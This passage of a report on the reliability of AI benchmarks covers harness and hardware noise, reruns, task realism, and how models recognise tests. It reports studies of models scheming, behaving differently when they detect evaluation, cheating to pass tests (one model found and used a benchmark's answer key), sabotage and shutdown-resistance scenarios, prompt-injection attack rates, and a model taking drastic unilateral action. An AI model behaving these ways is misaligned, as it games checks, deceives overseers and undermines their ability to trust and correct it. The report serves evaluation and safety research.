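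The two scores can't show which of the adapter's features made the difference, but other evidence also suggests that how a harness handles memory matters. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Lewis (2026) that changed only how a harness managed a model's limited working context. The model went from solving 43 of 169 problems to solving 72, a gain of 17 percentage points.

The interface the harness uses to call the model can have a similar effect. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports a 23-point difference on τ-Bench between its own interface and the standard one that most testing software uses. Epoch AI cites this self-reported figure as a reason to use each developer's own interface when measuring what a model can do.

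The effect of a harness depends on the model, so a reader can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number. In the flight-delay study, the larger model improved results by 0.0152 with the pi agent but by only 0.0055 with OpenCode. That comparison was exploratory, and the difference between these gains was no longer statistically clear on flights from a later year. Still, a harness that helped an old model may not help its successor as much.

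### Memory, crashes and time limits

An agent that writes software needs memory and processing power to install programs and run tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 and couldn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated this amount as a strict maximum and stopped any task that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

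Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six sets of limits, from a strict maximum to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict maximum, for two reasons.

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly reduced crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. With still more resources, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points. The model could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis software. Under tight limits, the installation runs out of memory before they have written any code, while a model that does the mathematics with basic tools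 can succeed.

The effect went in the same direction in several Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. Anthropic also gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. The score rose by only 1.54 points, and Anthropic gives no significance test. If those problems varied as much as the ones in the 500-task example, 1.54 points would be about 2.3 standard deviations, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

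Time limits can similarly affect results, because an agent has fewer chances to act before its time runs out if the server responds slowly. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day and suspects server traffic is the cause, but it hasn't measured the effect. It recommends running public coding tests at several times of day and on several days.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 deals with the problem by giving every task an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models now rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached it, and used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A generous limit therefore removes most of the noise, but a model that is slow or uses many tokens may still lose points for running out of time.

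Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points on coding leaderboards unless the testers documented and matched their set-ups. This rule of thumb is sensible, but it covers only differences in machines, not harnesses.

### When reruns succeed

Reruns are more likely to succeed if the testers publish a standard harness and the tasks don't need a complicated environment. IBM's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes reruns by the group behind *Every Eval Ever*, a shared database of results. The group reran models on tasks from HELM, a long-running set of evaluations, and put the old and new scores in the same format. The results mostly agreed, and the group traced the mismatches to faults in procedure.

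This is encouraging, especially compared with Angermeir and colleagues' results, but IBM's article doesn't give the number of models or tasks, or a figure for how close the scores were. HELM is also a favourable case because its harness is public.

The volunteers who maintain inspect_evals, an open-source collection of more than 70 tests, do a more demanding kind of rerun. They rewrite each test to run on the UK AI Security Institute's software and compare their scores with the published ones. They investigate any difference of more than 5%, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). Differences this large are fairly common because researchers don't publish settings such as the temperature or the exact model.

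Cost weakens these checks, because volunteers often run only a random subset of the tasks, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the tasks. Suppose they run 100 of the 500 tasks in the earlier example and compare the result with the published 70%. The subset may be easier or harder than the full set, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. With a tolerance of five points, about one in four faithful copies would fail. If results for each task were published, the volunteers could compare the same 100 tasks in both runs, and about one in nine faithful copies would fail.

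Full reruns are expensive even for simple tests. *Every Eval Ever* estimates that reproducing the results in its database once could cost up to $370,000, and that figure excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs.

### What a release must fix, record and repeat

For a rerun to be a fair check, the original testers have to fix whatever they control and record whatever they don't.

| Part of the set-up | Fix | Record |
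|---|---|---|
| Model | A dated version or a copy of the weights | The host, the interface and the dates of the runs |
| Generation | Temperature, reasoning setting and token limit | Number format, chips and batch size, if known |
| Harness | The version of the code, with its prompts and tools | Which memory features were on |
| Machine | Guaranteed and maximum resources for each task, and the time limit | Crashes and timeouts, by task |
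| Software and web | Library versions, the digest of the environment image and, if possible, saved pages | The pages each run retrieved and when |

Anthropic recommends setting guaranteed and maximum resources separately because a single figure leaves no room for brief spikes in memory use. Testers should set the two close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of three times the recommended amount met this condition, but other tests will need their own trials.

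When testers change a benchmark, they should say which old results still count. The Terminal-Bench team now uses version numbers to show this. A change to the first number means that the tasks, tools or resources are different, so everyone has to rerun the benchmark. A change to the second means that only the grader is different, so saved runs can be graded again. A change to the third means that old scores are still valid. The latest version is 4.0 rather than 3.1 because the resources and the set of tasks changed, so a score from 3.0 is not a fair target for a rerun on 4.0.

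How many times to repeat the test depends on the claim. Abbas and colleagues suggest repeating each question until the variation between answers (the prediction variance) is small compared with the variation in difficulty between questions (the data variance). In the 500-task example, three runs would reduce the prediction variance from 0.05 to 0.017, about a tenth of the data variance, which is enough for a claim about similar tasks in general. When the same tasks are rerun, differences in their difficulty don't affect the comparison, so further runs continue to make the check more precise.

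The original testers and those rerunning the evaluation should agree on a tolerance before they see the new score. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0 point and one run on each side, 95% of faithful reruns would score within 2.8 points of the original. With five runs on each side, 95% of the averages would be within 1.2 points of each other, so testers could detect set-up changes that have a much smaller effect on the score.

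## How closely tasks, environments and scoring match real work

Epoch AI calls the set-up of SWE-bench Verified realistic because the model receives the code before the fix and a description of the problem, as a project's maintainer would. The scoring is more artificial, because the benchmark only runs tests on a patch, while a maintainer reads it before accepting it. It helps to check each part of a benchmark separately, because one verdict on the whole would hide this difference.

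| Part of the test | Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Do they come from real work, and what did the testers leave out? | The source, the selection rules and the number of tasks rejected at each step |
| Tools and permissions | Can the model do what it could do in the product, and no more? | A comparison with the product's tools, and results with and without any that differ |
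| Environment | Do the files, services and errors resemble those in actual use? | The same requests sent to the real service and the simulated one |
| Users | Do real people ask, reply and change their minds in this way? | A comparison with a sample of real conversations |
| Time and cost | Would a user wait this long and pay this much? | Time and cost per task, and scores at several budgets |
| Consequences | Can the model take a harmful step, and does the score reflect how serious it is? | A log of attempted actions, with severity ratings |
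| Grader | Would the person who asked for the work accept what passes? | Blind review by such people, with human work as a baseline |

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, argue that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. In their hypothetical example, a robot controller passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulated gripper and clock behaved too perfectly. Running more of the same tests would not have exposed the problem. By the same rule, realistic tasks can't make up for an unrealistic grader if the claim is about finished work. A claim that a model can find the faulty file in a large project needs less evidence, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone would accept a patch.

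### Which tasks the testers chose

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from 12 real open-source projects, but they aren't a random sample of a maintainer's work. It includes only problems whose fixes maintainers merged, so it leaves out requests they turned down and problems nobody solved. Each fix must also come with tests that can grade it. In the part of the benchmark that METR (2026) studied, the original fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average, while the real changes in an earlier METR comparison averaged over 500. A high score is therefore stronger evidence about small, testable repairs than about larger changes.

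The problems also lose some context when they become test tasks. OpenAI points out that people wrote these descriptions for human collaboration, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A contributor who doesn't understand a request can ask, but the model has to work from the description. Testers can make the grading fairer by removing unclear problems, but then the test no longer covers finding out what someone wants, which is part of the job.

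SafePro, a 2026 benchmark described by Li, Fung and colleagues, tests whether agents behave safely in 275 professional tasks from 51 occupations in nine economic sectors. Most models behaved unsafely in about half of the tasks or more. This is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to one field, but an average of about five tasks per occupation is too few to show how often an agent would behave unsafely in a particular job. To estimate that, testers would also need to know how common each kind of task is in the job and weight the results accordingly.

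The number of tasks can also overstate their variety. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) wrote 80 tasks by hand, then had GPT-4o vary the social setting and characters to produce 356. They checked every task themselves, but each variant keeps the tools and central difficulty of its original. Error bars that treat all 356 as independent would therefore be too narrow.

### Tools, surroundings and users

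A single tool can greatly change an evaluation's result. Li, Fung and colleagues cite an experiment on scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who oversee it. The scheming rate fell from 59% to 3% when the experimenters removed one tool. If a product differs from the test in whether it includes that tool, the 59% is a poor guide to the product and the 3% is falsely reassuring.

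Testers can measure such effects by changing only the tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a model the same prompts and safety rules twice, once with working tools and once without. This isolates the effect of being able to act, though only for the task of transferring money. Restrictions outside the model can also affect results. Zhu and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure service may block requests under its own content policy, so a test through another interface may not reflect what Azure's users experience.

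The most direct evidence that an environment is realistic is a comparison with the real service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) imitates 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app. Its developers took 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures, and gave the real and simulated tools the same starting data. A simulation based only on the documentation returned generic error messages, while one based on the tools' observed behaviour reproduced the server's error codes and scored roughly three times as high on two measures of textual similarity. Including failures was sensible because agents often use error messages to decide what to do next. The check covers only individual responses, so it can't show whether the test accounts contain old files and contradictory messages, as a real account would.

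Simulated people are harder to check. In *OpenAgentSafety*, language models play coworkers and customers, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the models occasionally depart from their roles. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents that use risky third-party add-ons, has human experts check that each user's request is natural. Experts can catch requests that nobody would make, but only records of real use can show how often people make the others.

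A score from a run with a budget of 100 million tokens, as in UK AISI's test, describes what a user could get by paying for that many. The user's time also matters. A correct patch saves no time if it takes an hour to review and the maintainer could have written it in half an hour. METR set a useful precedent by asking its reviewers for both the review time and the time they would have needed to write the patch themselves.

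Safety testers have to let a model attempt something harmful without letting it do any harm. *OpenSkillRisk* replaces outside services with small programs that return a fixed response and record the request. If an agent tries to send a private file to a stranger, the program records the attempt but doesn't send the file. However, a fixed response can't show how the agent would react to a bank's fraud check or an angry reply. Scores can also hide how serious an action was. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues examined, only two weight harm by severity. Without such weights, a test can count an unnecessary notification the same as sending $10,000 to the wrong account.

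### A scale of environment fidelity

Li, Fung and colleagues sorted those 40 benchmarks of agent safety by how closely their environments resemble real ones.

| Level | What the model works with | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded logs | Saved interactions that it can read but not change | 0 |
| Imitated tools | Tool responses that a language model makes up | 1 |
| Sandboxed tools | Real or purpose-built tools in an isolated setting | 34 |
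| Containers | Real tools in an isolated copy of a computer system | 4 |
| Live systems | Real websites and services | 1 |

The first level is empty because tests based on logs measure whether a model recognises risky behaviour, and the study counted those separately.

Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that higher-fidelity benchmarks consistently produce higher unsafe rates than others that test similar risks. Their main evidence compares two published results. In *OpenAgentSafety*, which uses containers, models behaved unsafely in 50–86% of tasks with harmless requests. In ToolEmu, where GPT-4 imitates 311 tools, the rate was 23.9%. They attribute the difference partly to "security by incompetence", a phrase the developers of another benchmark use for cases where an agent looks safe because it cannot carry out the harmful action.

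If this were true in general, most of the 40 benchmarks would make agents look safer than they are. But nobody in this comparison changed only the environment.

### Could the tasks explain the difference?

ToolEmu's 23.9% is the rate for its safest agent, while the 50–86% in *OpenAgentSafety* is the range across all its models. The fairer comparison is between the safest agent in each, at 23.9% and about 50%. ToolEmu also dates from 2023, so its agents ran on older models.

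*OpenAgentSafety* also calculates its rates of unsafe behaviour only from runs in which the agent reached the risky part of the task. Many agents got stuck earlier, for example while logging in to a website. Across all types of request, the judge model found unsafe behaviour in 49% of the Claude Sonnet 4 runs that reached the risky part, but about 40% of its runs never got that far, so about 30% of all its runs were unsafe. Counting all runs lowers the rate for o3-mini, the worst model, from 73% to 41%.

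Correcting the grading errors, however, would widen the gap between *OpenAgentSafety* and ToolEmu. Two experts reviewed a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs from *OpenAgentSafety* and labelled 72% of them unsafe, twice the judge model's 36%, so these rates depend heavily on the grader. In ToolEmu, people confirmed only 69% of the failures that the automated evaluation had identified.

Differences in tasks could account for nearly all of the gap. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 85.7% of the *OpenAgentSafety* tasks with harmless requests but in only 30% of those with openly malicious ones, even though the environment was the same. The tasks with harmless requests have an easy solution that is unsafe. In one, GPT-4o writes a secret access key directly into a program's code, where others could find it. With fewer tasks like this, the same environment would produce a lower unsafe rate.

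Benchmarks of the same risk don't show a consistent pattern either. Several test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or email. On Agent Security Bench, a sandboxed test, the highest average attack success rate was 84.3%. On WASP, the only live benchmark, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases.

Li, Fung and colleagues' own experiment is a better test because it runs the same twelve models on two injection benchmarks. They classify InjecAgent as sandboxed and AgentDojo as containerised, and all twelve models had higher attack rates on AgentDojo. But GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had an attack rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, which is suspicious. The study calculated the AgentDojo rate as one minus the benchmark's security score. If that score counts successful attacks, the reported AgentDojo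 rates are the share of attacks that failed.

Models ranked similarly across most parts of AgentDojo, which Li, Fung and colleagues take as evidence that the 100% attack rates are genuine, but reversed scores would be just as consistent. If the scores are reversed, eight models would still have higher attack rates on AgentDojo, three would tie at zero, and Llama 4 Maverick would have a lower one (8% against 42%). The benchmarks also use different attacks. The study's own comparison table describes AgentDojo as a simulation, so it may not belong at the container level.

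The levels are only a rough guide to realism. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tools, which puts their test near the bottom of the scale. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated runs for real ones in 11.6% of comparisons. After the simulator was given more information and functions from the real deployment, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The improved simulation also produced rates of misaligned behaviour similar to those in actual use.

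A fair test of the fidelity finding would run the same tasks with the same models and grader in two environments, for example by rerunning *OpenAgentSafety* with a language model imitating its tools. The more realistic environment might not produce the higher unsafe rate, because realistic websites also stop some agents before they can do anything unsafe. Until someone runs such a test, the finding is a plausible hypothesis, and readers have no basis for adding a fixed amount to the unsafe rate from a simpler environment.

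### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

METR tested how well SWE-bench Verified's grader matches the judgement of project maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI models and decided whether they would merge each one. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

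Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes without saying who had written which patch. Maintainers had merged all 47, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says that roughly half of the patches that pass would not be merged.

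METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline uses only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Even at 55%, the gap would shrink only to about 16 points, so strict reviewing alone probably doesn't explain it.

The reviewers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Other patches broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, which means the tests were too lenient. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find such cases, because it covered only problems that o3 kept failing. The review also revealed differences between models that the tests couldn't detect. For example, GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

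METR may have overstated the gap, because it counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. It checked this assumption on 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With a sample this small, the true share of these problems could be almost 20%. OpenAI's audit had also found tests that reject valid patches, although those tests can reject bad patches too.

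Maintainers in the review didn't have their usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better. Still, the result shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean maintainers would merge 60% of a model's patches.

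It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1 points. METR suspects that other benchmarks that people relate to human work, such as GDPval-AA and UpBench, need similar caution, but it hasn't tested them in this way.

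### How benchmarks lose touch with actual use

A test can also become less realistic after publication because people start using AI differently. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 about this and other threats to external validity. One developer mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, which an older collection of harmful content would not cover. A developer working on mental health described online communities that keep finding new ways around safeguards. Ideas of harm also vary between places, and one developer said that people elsewhere may not recognise the same stereotypes as people in a Western country.

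The developers were more immediately concerned about contamination and about saturation, which happens when the leading models all score too highly for a test to separate them. One assumed that AI companies would quickly train on any prompt he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. He updated his benchmark regularly, but the other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They blamed the cost and the lack of incentives, and one had dropped his plans to maintain his benchmark partly because he didn't know whether anyone used it.

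Those who worked in industry said they didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate their companies' own systems. They relied on user logs, feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). These sources change as users do, so they can reveal new problems that a fixed set of questions would miss.

Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Li, Tang and colleagues recruited the interviewees through professional contacts and social media, and relied on what they chose to say about their own work. Even in a random sample, four out of five would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. None of the five named tool-using agents as their main focus, so their experience may not apply to tests like *OpenAgentSafety*.

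The interviews are still useful for identifying what can go wrong. Readers can check when the developers collected the material, when they last revised it, and whether they compared it with recent requests from users. A test of harmful medical advice from before the weight-loss drugs became popular may have good questions and a reliable grader, but a high score on it would be poor evidence that a model gives safe advice about those drugs.

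## Whether a model can tell a test from real use

Even a realistic test can contain clues that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If the model changes its behavior in response, the testers learn only how it behaves when it detects a test.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show how this can undermine a safety claim. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in actual use is below 10%. If test-like conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in actual use is 25%. The paper defines the evaluation differential as the rate in test-like conditions minus the rate in deployment-like ones, which here is −20 points. Repeating the same test would still give about 5%.

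Recognizing a test can also distort a model's capability scores. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that its questions came from the BrowseComp benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

To measure how differently a model behaves in tests and in real use, testers would need to give it the same tasks in both settings, but before release there is no real use to observe. Instead, they usually measure whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and then argue about how this affects its behaviour. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

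### What models state and what they can detect

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) counted such remarks in scenarios where a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first and 26.5% when it couldn't. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%.

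GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but the team couldn't read its reasoning, so its rate of zero isn't comparable with the other rates. Summaries of a model's reasoning can also leave out signs of awareness. In *Value Leakage* (2026), 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning traces showed clear awareness of being tested, compared with 2.6% of the summarised ones. A release that reports such a rate should state which version of the reasoning the testers read.

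The number of times a model mentions being tested also depends on whether testers count discarded versions of a conversation. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the model playing the user could rewind the conversation and try again, and it sometimes did so because the tested model had mentioned a test. The final versions therefore contain fewer such remarks than the full set of attempts. A remark also doesn't necessarily mean the model believed it was being tested, since models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

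A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into text and found signs of recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and under 1% of real conversations. Outsiders can rarely run this check because it requires access to the model's internals.

Researchers have also studied unstated test recognition in models trained to write Python code with type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) more often in tests than in real use. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A 7.0% gap in type hints between test and deployment conditions remained, and in a second model the gap was 65.3%. But *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness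 by implanting eval* reports that similar models state nearly all their awareness by default and leave a significant amount unstated only when told to answer without reasoning. These results show that a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning them, but not how often this happens in models that weren't trained to do so.

Testers can instead ask a model directly whether a conversation came from a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with 37 openly available models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, and people had scored 0.819 in an earlier study. Much of the models' ability came from recognising the format of benchmark questions. When the researchers varied the format independently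 of the context, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done well before did no better than guessing.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on a model's awareness of being tested, and prompted detection as probably closer to an upper bound. A model told to look for a test will usually look harder than one busy with a task. The upper bound is less secure, because a model could hide its awareness by answering wrongly when asked.

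### Ratings and the realism win rate

A judge model can also rate how realistic a transcript is, usually from 0 to 10. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports two problems with such ratings. The paper's judge gave most transcripts one of only a few scores, and it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. A low rating is hard to interpret if real sessions also get low ratings.

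They therefore prefer the realism win rate. A judge sees a test transcript next to a real one and ranks them by realism. With *m* test transcripts and *n* real ones, the measure is

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic / (*m* × *n*)

For example, 50 test transcripts and 25 real ones make 1,250 pairs. If the judge mistakes the test for the real transcript in 410 of them, the rate is 32.8%. Parity is 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A rate near zero means the judge nearly always spots the test.

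If a judge prefers test transcripts to real ones well over 50% of the time, it is detecting some difference between them and misreading it, so a rate that high doesn't mean the two are indistinguishable. Ahlqvist and colleagues report a rate of 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5 even before they tried to improve their tests.

The rate also depends on the real transcripts in the comparison. If they are all routine coding sessions and the tests involve sabotage, a judge can do well by picking the more dramatic transcript as the test. To reduce this problem, Kissane and colleagues made a second set with ten coding sessions, ten chats with harmful requests and ten chats with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

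### Giving the tester real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues used the win rate to improve Petri, an open-source tool for testing model behaviour. In Petri, an auditor model simulates the user and the results of the tested model's tool calls. The auditor normally also generates the system prompt, tools and code, which can look artificial, so the team gave it a library of real ones to copy or adapt.

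They tried this on five scenarios about reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. In each, the user asks the model to fix code so that it passes a test, but forbids changing the test, which is impossible to pass honestly. With ten runs of each scenario, the average win rate against real coding sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. Recognising a test may have little effect on this kind of cheating, or the model may still have recognised the test, as the judge did in about two-thirds of pairs. With 50 runs per condition, the experiment could also reliably detect only a change well above 20 percentage points if the model cheated about half the time. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic version, with wide error bars. Kissane and colleagues call this a preliminary step.

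Real materials helped much less when the scenario was unusual. In one scenario, a model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent the shutdown. With real materials alone, the win rate against the mixed set stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more realistic detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%.

### How reliable is the win rate?

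The order in which a judge sees the two transcripts can change the result. In experiments in March and April 2026, Menon used Petri to make ten test transcripts, five about resisting shutdown and five about scheming. Two judges compared them with ten real conversations in both orders, three times each.

Both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. The order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 described one transcript as reading like "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but as genuine research work when it came second. If the test transcript's win rate averages 30% and the order effect is 40 points, the test wins 10% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, so testers who always put it second would report parity.

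Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias, but the averages still disagreed with the same judges' ratings of single transcripts. No test transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, so test transcripts should have won 0% of the comparisons. They won 28–45% with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 4.4–7% with Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 seems less certain when comparing two transcripts than when rating one. Menon leaves open whether single ratings or paired comparisons better reflect the awareness that matters during a test.

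Ten test and ten real transcripts are too few to give precise figures, and repeating the comparisons doesn't change that. The experiment also used only two judges, both from Anthropic, and its prompt differed slightly from Kissane and colleagues'. Still, the order effect appeared in both scenarios with both judges, so it is worth taking into account.

Sonnet 4.5 was also the main judge in Kissane and colleagues' study. An order effect there would have influenced the win rates both with and without real materials, so the increase is more trustworthy than the 32.8% itself. Single ratings also improved and the model mentioned testing less often, which supports the increase. The 32.8% still can't be compared with a win rate from a different judge. When Menon tried the real-materials method on the shutdown and scheming scenarios, Opus 4.5 gave a win rate of 0% in a pilot of 50 comparisons, even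 with the test in the favoured second position.

### Critique refinement and real harnesses

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed two further ways to make Petri more realistic. The first, critique refinement, uses extra computing power to improve each of the auditor's actions, such as a user message or a tool result.

In the main version, the auditor writes four candidates for its next action. A copy of the model under test reads each candidate and explains what makes it look like a test, and the auditor rewrites the candidate. The copy then chooses between the old and new versions. After two rounds, the four remaining candidates go through a knockout, and the auditor uses the winner.

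The second method is a harness called DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness). It runs the model inside a real coding product such as Claude Code and intercepts the requests between the two. The model receives the product's own system prompt, tools and reminders, while the auditor still controls what happens.

| Model under test | Win rate with critique refinement | Win rate with DISH, coding tests only |
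|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not in the main comparison | 1% → 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Each model judged its own tests, so the table can't show which model had the most realistic tests. Opus 4.8's rates may be low because it is good at spotting tests. The gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. On the coding tests, combining the two methods gave every model its highest win rate, but for GPT-5.5 that was only 9%.

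Critique refinement is also circular, because the same model helps to write the test and then judges how realistic it is. Some of the gain may come from matching that model's criteria for realism. Other models scored how often the tested model mentioned a test, and those scores also fell, though less clearly for GPT-5.5. But fewer mentions don't prove that the model mistook the test for real use. In a separate experiment with Opus 4.7, the average score for stated awareness fell from 0.19 to under 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, yet the model still picked out the test in 89% of pairs.

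**The more realistic tests also drifted away from their purpose.** A judge scored how closely each test followed its intended scenario, again from 0 to 1, and the score for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The drift came from the copy of GPT-5.5 that wrote the critiques, which mentioned the test's specific goal in only about 9% of them, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Win rates also rose in the tests that stayed close to their scenarios, so drift doesn't explain the whole gain. But removing the sabotage is the easiest way to make a sabotage test look real, so a release that uses this method should report adherence next to realism.

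The method also changed what the models did. A judge's score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. However, the content of the tests had changed too. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after it found wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could reach no one else. The realistic versions never created that situation. They were subtler and more gradual, and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. This comparison therefore can't show how much of the change in behaviour came from the new content and how much came from the models being less likely to recognise the tests.

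Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using a similar amount of computing power to run longer tests with several attempts. The most concerning attempts contained worse behaviour than critique refinement produced, but they looked less realistic. Choosing the most realistic attempt inflated the measured win rate. For Sonnet 4.6, it was 25.8% against the real transcripts used to make the choice, but 17.6% against others. The final win rate should therefore be measured against fresh transcripts.

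### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

A model may suspect a test because a tool result looks fake, or because nobody would normally ask it to do such a thing. The UK case study separates these two causes. Souly and colleagues built an imitation of Claude Code on top of Petri and compared three kinds of transcript:

- real sessions in which their own staff used Claude Code
- simulated sessions with tasks taken from those real sessions
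- simulated sessions with opportunities to sabotage safety research

The first two kinds of session have similar tasks, so a model that can tell them apart is mostly noticing the environment. When models were shown one of each in random order, the best model identified the simulated session 62% of the time (equivalent to a win rate of 38%), and most did worse than chance. The sabotage sessions were much easier to pick out, and the models often cited an unusually sensitive or high-stakes situation. This part covers only three Claude models because the team didn't test GPT-5 in it.

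The near-parity result may already be out of date. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran a similar check on newer models, starting each test with the first message of a real coding session. Even with the better method for each model, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The two studies used different simulations and prompts, so newer models may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a simulation that one generation of models couldn't reliably tell from real use should be rechecked on the next. Replaying real conversations is more promising because it gives rates of stated awareness close to those in actual use.

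If the task itself makes a model suspect a test, a more realistic environment can't remove that suspicion. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task, rather than the realism of the scenario, drove awareness in openly available models. Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion doesn't always spoil a test, because if users also give the model such tasks, it will be suspicious then too, and the test will still represent real use.

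Kissane and colleagues' results give this argument some support. When their judge compared real transcripts with each other, it ranked the chats with harmful requests as the least realistic. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also mentioned testing in about 1% of their replies to real harmful requests. The argument doesn't work for tasks that hardly ever occur in real use, which probably include most of the sabotage scenarios for now.

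### Does recognition change behaviour?

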